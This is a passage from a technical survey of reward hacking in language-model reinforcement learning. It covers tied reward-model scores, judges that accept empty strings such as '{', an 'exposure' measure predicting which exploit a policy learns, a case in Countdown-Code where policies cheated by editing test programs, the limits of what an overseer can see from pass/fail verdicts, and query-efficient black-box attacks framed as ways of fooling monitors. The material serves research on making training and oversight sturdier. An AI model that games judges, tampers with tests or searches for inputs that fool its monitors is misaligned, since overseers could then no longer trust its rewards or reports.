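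Clustering increased the average running time of GRPO by 15%. Using 12 dropout samples instead of 3 barely changed cluster quality. Another approach is to train the reward model to output its own uncertainty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that a model of this type, given additional coarse labels, resisted reward hacking better during training.

### Results on a benchmark with ties

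RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, includes a "Ties" section whose prompts can have several correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on it and counted scores as tied if they differed by at most 10% of the normalized range. The last two columns show one of the benchmark's own measures, the share of prompts on which every correct answer scored above every wrong one.

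| Reward model | Ability, raw | Ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | All correct above all wrong, raw | All correct above all wrong, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

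Clustering raised specificity for every model, and also raised the average of ability and specificity. The harm from clustering looks modest for individual pairs, but not on the benchmark's stricter measure, which counts the whole prompt as a failure if one correct answer shares a cluster with a wrong one.

A simple threshold at the median score for each prompt did much worse. Discriminative ability fell to 66–68%, and the average of the two measures was lower than for the raw scores. A median threshold passes about half the answers, however many are correct, so it is usually misplaced. Averaging four dropout scores into one did not help either, which suggests that the benefit of clustering comes from creating ties.

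### Results in training

To test whether training exploits errors within ties, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models with a known flaw. Most of the preference data favored answers that followed instructions correctly. The other 10% or 20% compared two equally correct answers and favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers then trained policies against these reward models.

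With 20% of the data favoring hedging, the policy trained on the raw score at first followed instructions better, then got worse as it hedged more. Its answers to one riddle named a casino but used "possibly" more and more often. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and settled on a sensible answer. With 10%, training on the raw score did less damage, although correctness still declined. Clipping extreme scores to bound the reward worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

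This experiment closely matches the theory, because the flaw was designed to act mostly between equally correct answers. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the four existing reward models, whose flaws were not planted. They used GRPO with two strengths of KL penalty and three runs of each configuration, and tested the trained models on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). Before training, the model scored 77.5 on IFEval, 77.3 on GSM8K and 47.2 on MATH. Clustering improved the score by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted none of the other 14 as significantly worse. The results on MATH were as follows.

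| Reward model | Light penalty, raw | Light penalty, clustered | Heavy penalty, raw | Heavy penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

On this test, clustering mostly limited the damage from poor training signals. It helped most with GRM under a light penalty and with ArmoRM, but even then the policies trained with clustering scored below the untrained model. With Skywork V1, where raw scores already worked, clustering added about one point. With Skywork V2, the averages fell. One of the three runs under the heavy penalty collapsed because the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened with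 raw scores. Three runs are too few to tell whether clustering affects how often this happens. All these experiments used one base model and one training algorithm.

### Whether more variance is better

Merging scores reduces their spread, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* argues that a smaller spread can slow learning. Its experiments trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, with another reward model again defining true quality. The variance of the scores on the initial policy's answers predicted the gain in true quality after one pass through the data (correlation 0.83), but accuracy in ranking those answers did not (−0.28). One of the reward models was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, because it was made by compressing the true scores while preserving their order. Quality improved much more slowly with it than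 with a model that had 66% accuracy and a variance of 0.63. For the first few passes, an imperfect reward model could work better than the true score.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance between good and bad answers is useful, while variance among equally good answers is harmful. In their model with evenly spread noise, the balance changes as training raises the share p of answers that are good. Quality contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the score and noise contributes 1/12, in units of s². Noise therefore accounts for 25% of the variance when half the answers are good, 64% when 95% are good, and all of it when every answer is good.

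This may reconcile the two findings. Early in training, high variance often reflects real differences in quality, and the correlations above cover only the first pass. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that with longer training, true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model than under the true score, and may fall because of reward hacking. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that coarser rewards could slow learning and limit how good the policy becomes.

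Finer rewards don't always speed up learning, however. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers that earn partial credit. In the simplest version of its model, training raises or lowers each answer at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The rate is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the policy moves toward the mediocre answer. If the mediocre answer's reward were also −1, only the best answer would have a positive advantage.

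Shang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a small model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while an all-or-nothing reward for satisfying both led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward can work only if the model sometimes satisfies both constraints by chance.

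Benchmark measures predict such outcomes only weakly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and compared the resulting gains with several versions of ranking accuracy. Some versions ignored mistakes that should be harmless according to the researchers' theory. These usually predicted the gains better, but the correlation with the gain in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The average of ability and specificity needs the same kind of test on more than four reward models.

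### High scores for gibberish

The calculations about ties assume that the reward model's errors stay about the same size, but optimization can lead to text where they are far larger. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Skywork V2 that ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.48 on average. Two sets of optimized gibberish, made of repeated fragments and words from different languages, averaged 33.64 and 43.78. In the first set, 97.6% scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, and in the second set all 800 did. Random strings averaged −3.42 and never scored higher than the GPT-5 answer, so the model doesn't reward text just for being unfamiliar.

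A threshold that passes the typical GPT-5 answer would also pass nearly all of this gibberish. Both would get the same verdict, so a policy would gain nothing by moving from a good answer to gibberish. But a policy that can't write a good answer could still pass by writing gibberish, and yes/no judges have exploitable errors of their own. Clustering would probably preserve the wrong ranking, because the average gaps of 16 and 26 points are larger than the Δ of 10 used for Skywork V2. A KL penalty protects better against this failure, because the original model almost never writes such text.

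## Learned judges that give yes/no verdicts

A yes/no judge gives every accepted answer the same reward, so a policy gains nothing by abandoning good answers for gibberish. Every rejected answer also gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which ones were close to being accepted. To exploit such a judge, the policy must first happen to write a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). With a yes/no reward, this factor is the same for every accepted answer, so accepted answers keep the relative frequencies they had in the original model, as Li, Pandey and Chen note in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026).

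Suppose the original model solves a math problem 20% of the time and writes a lone "{" once in 10,000 answers. The judge accepts both, and β is 0.1. The trained policy then writes "{" only about once in 2,000 answers. If a reward model instead gave a score of 1 to the correct answer, 2 to "{" and 0 to everything else, the trained policy would write "{" 92% of the time.

The protection disappears on a problem that the model never solves. The model has no correct answers that could earn reward alongside "{", and under the same formula "{" makes up 69% of the trained policy's answers even with a yes/no reward. But a real training run learns from samples, so it can reinforce "{" only after the policy has written it.

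### Empty answers that pass

Strong judges accept some answers that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and were typically openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had the reference answer for comparison.

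They then submitted ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, as answers to five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted them only 0.1% of the time after training that included 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers.

Newer judges differ widely in how often they accept strings that don't answer the question. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two models released in 2026 on 471 math problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" as the answer to 84.7% of them, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of 14 test strings on at most 1.5%. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) found that text without any answer can still get a passing verdict from judges as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet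 4.6.

Training doesn't always exploit a judge's weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) used a small reasoning model as a judge and also fine-tuned a copy of it to grade more accurately. The original accepted empty symbols such as "{" 24% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy accepted them 30% of the time. The policy exploited only the fine-tuned copy. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward surged as it learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish.

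### Measuring exposure before training

Lyu and colleagues propose that exploitation depends on the policy as well as the judge. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers sampled per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and a is the pattern's acceptance rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2.13% of answers and passes 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3.

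Lyu and colleagues tested this idea with 14 patterns, including single symbols, gibberish, false claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages.

1. Submit one fixed string for each pattern (a fresh random string for gibberish) as the answer to 471 problems, and record how often the judge accepts it.
2. Fine-tune the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern makes up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Three starting policies rotate these doses, so every pattern gets every dose once.
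3. Sample 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems to measure how often it produces each pattern. Calculate and record the exposures.
4. Train the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. A hidden program checks which answers are really correct.

The second step, seeding, makes patterns common enough to study and varies their frequency independently of the judge's errors. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

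There were 36 main runs. Twenty-four paired each of four judges with each of three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and the last three used an unseeded policy.

### Which pattern the policy exploits first

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In each of those 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure of the 14 patterns. The table compares exposure with its two components. The last column gives the probability that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one, pooled over the 24 runs with the first four judges.

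| Basis for prediction | Correct first pattern, out of 12 runs | Exploited pattern ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 97.4% |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 93.7% |
| Frequency in the starting policy alone | 2 | 84.7% |

Acceptance rate alone does nearly as well in the last column because most patterns are rarely accepted and so are easy to rule out. It does much worse at choosing among the patterns the judge does accept. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency.

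Exposure may also explain Huang and colleagues' result. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges from that comparison. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one. That was the only run where the original judge's highest exposure was above 1.92, the lowest value at which any exploitation occurred in the main runs.

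These 12 runs started from only three policies, and the seeded patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more starting policies with just two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the more frequent pattern had the lower acceptance rate. The table shows one run for each pair.

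| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers | Acceptance rate | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, at step 60 |
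| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Acceptance rate alone would have predicted the wrong order for the first two pairs, and frequency alone would have for the third.

Exposure also predicts when exploitation starts. Across the 12 main runs, the starting step was close to 281 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved it. By the time exploitation started, the judge had rewarded the pattern between 234 and 804 times. Plausibly, a policy needs a few hundred rewards to adopt a pattern, and exposure measures how quickly it starts to collect them. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation started earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

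Blocking a known pattern may not help for long. In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy switched to another, with exploitation starting only 10 and 20 steps later. Across the four runs, exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none.

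Later in training, acceptance rate matters more. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy also began to exploit "Thought process:" at step 50, and this pattern had replaced "{" by step 300. When nearly all of a group's responses use "{", the group's average reward is close to 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts "{". A response that uses "Thought process:" has an 86% chance of acceptance, so its advantage is positive on average, while the average advantage of "{" is near zero. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which exploit appears first, but not which one eventually dominates.

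### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Hard problems were those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. It did so in 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty.

GRPO's normalization explains much of this difference. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers. The mean reward is q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). (It divides by 7 instead of 8, as is usual for a sample, so the advantages come out slightly smaller than in the earlier examples.) An accepted answer has a reward of 1, so its advantage is

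(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If an exploit is the only accepted answer in its group, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight answers, q is 3/4 and the advantage is about 0.54. The same verdict therefore has more than four times the effect on the policy update in the first group. In the runs, judges that accepted the patterns at appreciable rates initially accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. The advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

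The difference would remain even without dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO omits. An accepted answer's advantage would then be 1 − q, which Lyu and colleagues put at about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

The formula covers only accepted exploits, but rejections also affect whether a pattern spreads. Training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern with a 61% acceptance rate easily meets this condition on hard problems. On easy problems it earns about the same reward as an ordinary answer, so training does little to reinforce it. In one run on hard problems, the fake system message didn't spread because the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the starting policy's answers (30% versus 26%).

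Easier problems also reduced hacking in the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, where a program gave the main reward. But Lyu and colleagues drew their easy and hard problems from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the contrast.

### Exploitation without seeding

Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in any run without seeding. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have started with an exposure below 0.03. Three unseeded runs used the judge most vulnerable to these patterns, and a fourth used the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues' policy had exploited. None led to exploitation within 300 steps. In the fourth run, the policy produced a pattern only five times in 76,800 answers.

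These results support a causal role for frequency, because seeding changed how often the policy wrote each pattern while the judges stayed the same. They don't show how often policies learn to exploit a yes/no judge in practice. The study used one small policy, short runs, math problems with whole-number answers, and patterns already known to fool judges. Larger policies may find other patterns, and a developer can't calculate the exposure of a pattern nobody has thought to test.

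In runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, policies exploited a yes/no judge without deliberate seeding. Huang and colleagues' policy had 7 billion parameters, and its reward surged only after about 450 iterations, so larger models or longer runs may reach exploits that the unseeded runs did not. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a GPT-4o check throughout training. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw no exploitation of a smaller version of xVerify, which accepted no test string on more than 0.4% of problems.

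Ordinary training data can seed cheating by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles with a pass/fail reward from a test program that the models could edit. Two of eight models learned to cheat with no preparation. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. Most of the other models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and two reached peak rates of 80% to 90%. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of examples, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating start earlier. We would expect this if learning to cheat depends on exposure, since the test program stayed the same and only the frequency of cheats changed.

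The onset also varied in a study that planted biases in the judge instead of the policy. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed bonus to a judge's score for answers with a certain feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, and the researchers suggest this is because the policy rarely produced the feature.

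The judge errors that an optimizer is most likely to exploit may be ordinary near misses rather than strange strings. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions without seeding. A judge gave a yes/no verdict on each checklist item, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. At regular checks, three stronger judges reviewed the items for which the policy had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of this credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

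Typical errors were giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim. Policies often write such answers. In a made-up example with 256 answers per step, a near miss that makes up 10% of answers and passes 20% of the time has an exposure of 5.1 expected passes per step, compared with 0.02 for a "{" that appears once in 10,000 answers and passes 85% of the time.

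With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. On ordinary answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B gave credit that the stronger judges denied on about 5% of items, compared with 10% to 20% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 was only slightly better, at just over 4%. A better judge greatly reduced exploitation, but combining many yes/no verdicts still rewarded some errors.

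### Errors that recur across problems

A judge's overall false-positive rate is a poor guide to risk partly because it doesn't show whether the same wrong answer passes on many problems. Li and colleagues isolated this factor in a small multiplication task with 64 problems. Their judge accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer on each problem, so its false-positive rate stayed the same while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

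Before training, about 13% of the policy's accepted answers were wrong. Training lowered this figure to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16% on average, and the policy's true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. Sharing has this effect because all the problems train the same weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, while each rejection by the judge makes it less likely. Wider sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training was stable, but hacking rose above its starting level only at some learning rates.

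A string such as "{" is an extreme case because it is the same on every problem. The acceptance rate that Lyu and colleagues measured is in effect the share of problems on which the judge accepts the string. Fixing a judge's errors in proportion to their number is therefore inefficient. Li and colleagues compared two sets of fixes that removed the same number of errors, and the trained policy's accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend first fixing the errors that the policy already makes on many problems.

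### What verdicts hide from an overseer

Yes/no verdicts also make training harder to supervise. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control system would allow or block a request. A program could calculate exactly which features of the request had determined the decision, and so measure how accurate each explanation was. One reward checked only whether the model stated the right decision. It reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of 150 training steps then gave no signal. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen a perfect score, although the true quality of the explanations went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error.

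A graded but flawed reward did more damage. It measured whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to cite too many. This reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. Training on the exact measure of quality raised true quality to 0.871. In this comparison, the yes/no reward was safer than the flawed graded one, but the model learned almost nothing from it.

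More logging can't help an overseer detect wrong answers that the judge accepts if the logs contain no independent evidence of correctness. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. If the judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, training proceeds the same way, and the records of answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution. No analysis of those records can tell the cases apart, so an overseer needs outside checks on some accepted answers. The same argument applies to a continuous score, since it too comes only from the judge. A threshold also discards differences that the judge did detect.

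Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out exactly what an overseer loses in this way. He treats each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score s with a cutoff τ. A stretch replaces every score with

s′ = τ + d(s − τ),

where d is a positive number. If d is greater than 1, scores move away from the cutoff, and if it is less than 1, they move toward it. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes.

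For example, suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and passes those above 6. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so the cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean and 16% of answers pass. A stretch with d = 2 changes the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 2, so the cutoff is still one standard deviation above the mean and 16% still pass. An answer that scored 4 now scores 2, but an overseer who sees only the verdicts can't tell that the failing answers have become worse.

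If the judge also reports a third grade, "partially met", for scores from 3 to 6, the overseer can see the change, because the share of answers scoring below 3 rises from 2% before the stretch to 31% after it. Two cutoffs are enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation. The cutoffs are 3 points apart, so knowing how many standard deviations separate them gives the standard deviation, and the share of answers above either cutoff then gives the mean.

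Cole's theorem extends this to a judge that grades several criteria at once. It assumes that the scores on all criteria jointly follow a normal distribution both before and after the change. Two such distributions give every combination of passes and failures the same probability if and only if one is a stretch of the other around the cutoffs, where each criterion can have its own stretch factor d. A stretch therefore can't be detected even from records of which criteria pass together. If a criterion has at least three grades with fixed cutoffs, its d must equal 1, so stretching its scores would change the grade probabilities, but scores on the remaining pass/fail criteria can still be stretched undetected.

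To see whether the effect would be large enough to detect, Cole fitted this model to a Qwen3.5-27B judge that graded seven criteria in answers to math and college science problems. He stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases. None changed the pass/fail results, but with three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. This is a best case, because the test used the exact original and stretched distributions, which a real overseer would have to estimate.

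Even a finer scale can't reveal every change. Any scale with a limited number of grades hides movements within a grade, and even a continuous score can't distinguish real improvement from a change that raises each criterion's score by the same amount as real improvement would. A policy might produce such a change by learning a confident, flattering style that impresses the judge on every criterion. Cole constructed two policies that differed by 18 percentage points in estimated accuracy but had identical three-grade results across all 2,187 possible combinations. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the judge, such as known correct answers.

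Cole constructed these cases mathematically and did not find them in trained policies. Four searches through real answers found no exact blind case, and ten runs that rewarded presentation over soundness all produced changes visible in the grades. The normal model fit the math and science data only approximately and failed on a set of medical conversations.

Cole recommends that developers keep at least three grades and use them in the reward as 0, 0.5 and 1. The theorem supports only the first part of this advice, because it concerns what an overseer can see, not how a policy responds to the reward. A developer could record the grades for the overseer and still train on the verdict alone.

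## What gradients, scores and verdicts are worth to an outside attacker

An outside attacker can't retrain the monitor or the model it watches, so the attacker has to search for an input that the monitor misjudges. How long the search takes depends on what the attacker sees. Researchers have measured this best for image classifiers. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a barely visible change that makes the label wrong. The changed image is called an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder.

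### Levels of access

An attacker with an image classifier's weights can compute how each pixel affects the scores. An attacker who sees only the scores has to estimate this by changing the image, and one who sees only the labels gets the same label after almost every small change.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks that received different kinds of feedback from the same classifier. The attacks were targeted and could change each pixel by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who saw the scores for all labels needed a median of 11,550 queries. The median rose to 49,624 when the attacker saw only the top label and its score, and to about 2.7 million when the attacker saw only the top label. Hiding all the scores therefore raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold.

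The label-only attack needed so many queries because it had to estimate a score from labels. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and recorded how often the classifier still gave the target label. Noise changes the label less often when the image is well inside the target label's region than when it is near the edge, so this share can substitute for a score, but it is imprecise. With 50 noisy copies, its standard error can be as large as 0.07, and reducing that to 0.01 can take 2,500 copies.

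### Why verdicts suffice near a boundary

Labels reveal more if the attacker asks about images on the boundary between success and failure. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) bases its attack on this idea. Let S(x) be positive if the image x fools the classifier, negative if it doesn't, and zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only the sign of S.

From an image on the boundary, take a small random step of length δ in direction u. The value of S changes by about δ times ∇S·u, so the verdict is +1 if the step has a component along the gradient and −1 if it has a component against it. The attacker tries B random directions, multiplies each one by its verdict and averages the results:

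(1/B) Σ sign(S(x + δu)) · u.

Multiplying each step by its verdict makes the parts that cross the boundary all point the same way. These add up in the average, while the parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel because they are as likely to point one way as the other. The average therefore points roughly along the gradient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that its expected direction approaches the gradient's as δ shrinks to zero.

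At the boundary, a verdict is nearly as useful to the attacker as a score. If an image has m pixel values and B is much smaller than m, the direction estimated from B verdicts has a cosine of about 0.80 · √(B/m) with the gradient. Measuring B changes in the score would give √(B/m), as with the linear probe. The factor 0.80 is √(2/π), so the attacker needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many verdicts as scores for the same accuracy. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so a hundred verdicts give a cosine of 0.021 and a hundred scores give 0.026. For a random direction, the typical size of the cosine is 0.0026.

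Most of the extra queries go to reaching the boundary and returning to it. The attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label but looks very different from the original. Each round uses a binary search to find the boundary between the current image and the original, estimates the gradient there, and takes a step. A binary search accurate to one part in a thousand takes ten queries, and the early rounds mainly bring the image closer to the original. An attacker who sees scores can start at the original image and usually learns something from every query.

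On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the untargeted attack needed a median change of 0.057 per pixel after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. Targeted attacks needed a change of 0.091 after 20,000 queries. On smaller images, targeted attacks matched methods that use the classifier's weights after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

### How the cost of verdicts has fallen

Verdict-only attacks have come to need far fewer queries since 2018. The method of Cheng and colleagues, which minimizes the distance to the boundary, took between 71,100 and 237,342 queries per image on ResNet-50, depending on how small the change had to be. It also fooled decision trees, which have no useful gradient, within 30,000 queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) studies budgets of under 1,000 queries. Its method saves queries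 by searching among smooth patterns instead of adjusting every pixel separately.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the median to 39 queries. The attack chooses its starting pattern from the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. It then reverses the pattern block by block and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer. It fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of the 200 images within 50 queries, 97.5% within 1,000, and all of them within 5,000. The mean was 180 queries because a minority of images took far more.

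*Square Attack* (2019) is the closest comparison that uses scores. It tested the same type of classifier with the same limit on the change to the image. The attack alters random square patches and keeps an alteration if the scores move in the right direction. All the results in the table allow a change of 0.05 per pixel.

| Source | Attack | Attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
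| Ilyas and colleagues | targeted | all scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | targeted | top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | targeted | top label | 90% | about 2,700,000 |
| *Square Attack* | untargeted | all scores | 100% | 11 |
| Liu and colleagues | untargeted | top label | 100% | 39 |

In the untargeted rows, an attacker with verdicts needs three to four times as many queries as one with scores. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different images and the verdict-only method is seven years newer. The newer method's starting pattern could also help an attacker who has scores. The targeted rows show a far larger gap, but they compare methods from 2018.

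Scores had a larger advantage in a comparison within one study, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its score-based attack altered images while an image generator was redrawing them. On ResNet-50, this attack did better than a label-only attack that was allowed ten times as many queries. However, the label-only attack was adapted from an older method and had a different starting point, so the difference isn't due to the feedback alone.

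*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives the usual estimate that attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels. Liu and colleagues' results show that this is out of date for untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers, where a typical image now takes dozens of queries with either scores or labels. Scores still give attackers an advantage, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

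Published query counts also depend on how researchers run each other's methods. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 21% of images after 5,000 queries. But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured a median change of 0.017 after the same number of queries, so more than half of their attacks were within the 0.05 limit. The number of queries needed may therefore have fallen less since 2019 than the newer comparison suggests.

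None of these counts carries over directly to monitors of language models, because an attacker can't change words by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Gradient masking

Having the weights normally gives an attacker the strongest position. But a classifier's derivative can be useless even when adversarial examples lie close by, a condition called gradient masking. For example, a classifier might compute a number z and output the probability σ(z), with a threshold at 0.5. Multiplying z by 10 before converting it changes no verdicts, so the classifier makes the same mistakes as before. But where z was 4, the derivative of the output with respect to z falls from 0.018 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. An attack that follows this derivative then has no direction to move in. The attacker can avoid the problem by differentiating z instead.

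Defensive distillation, an early defense, trained a second network to reproduce the first network's probabilities. It stopped the attacks known at the time, but later attacks got past it. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) explains that the defense destroyed the gradients the earlier attacks relied on "instead of reducing the model's error".

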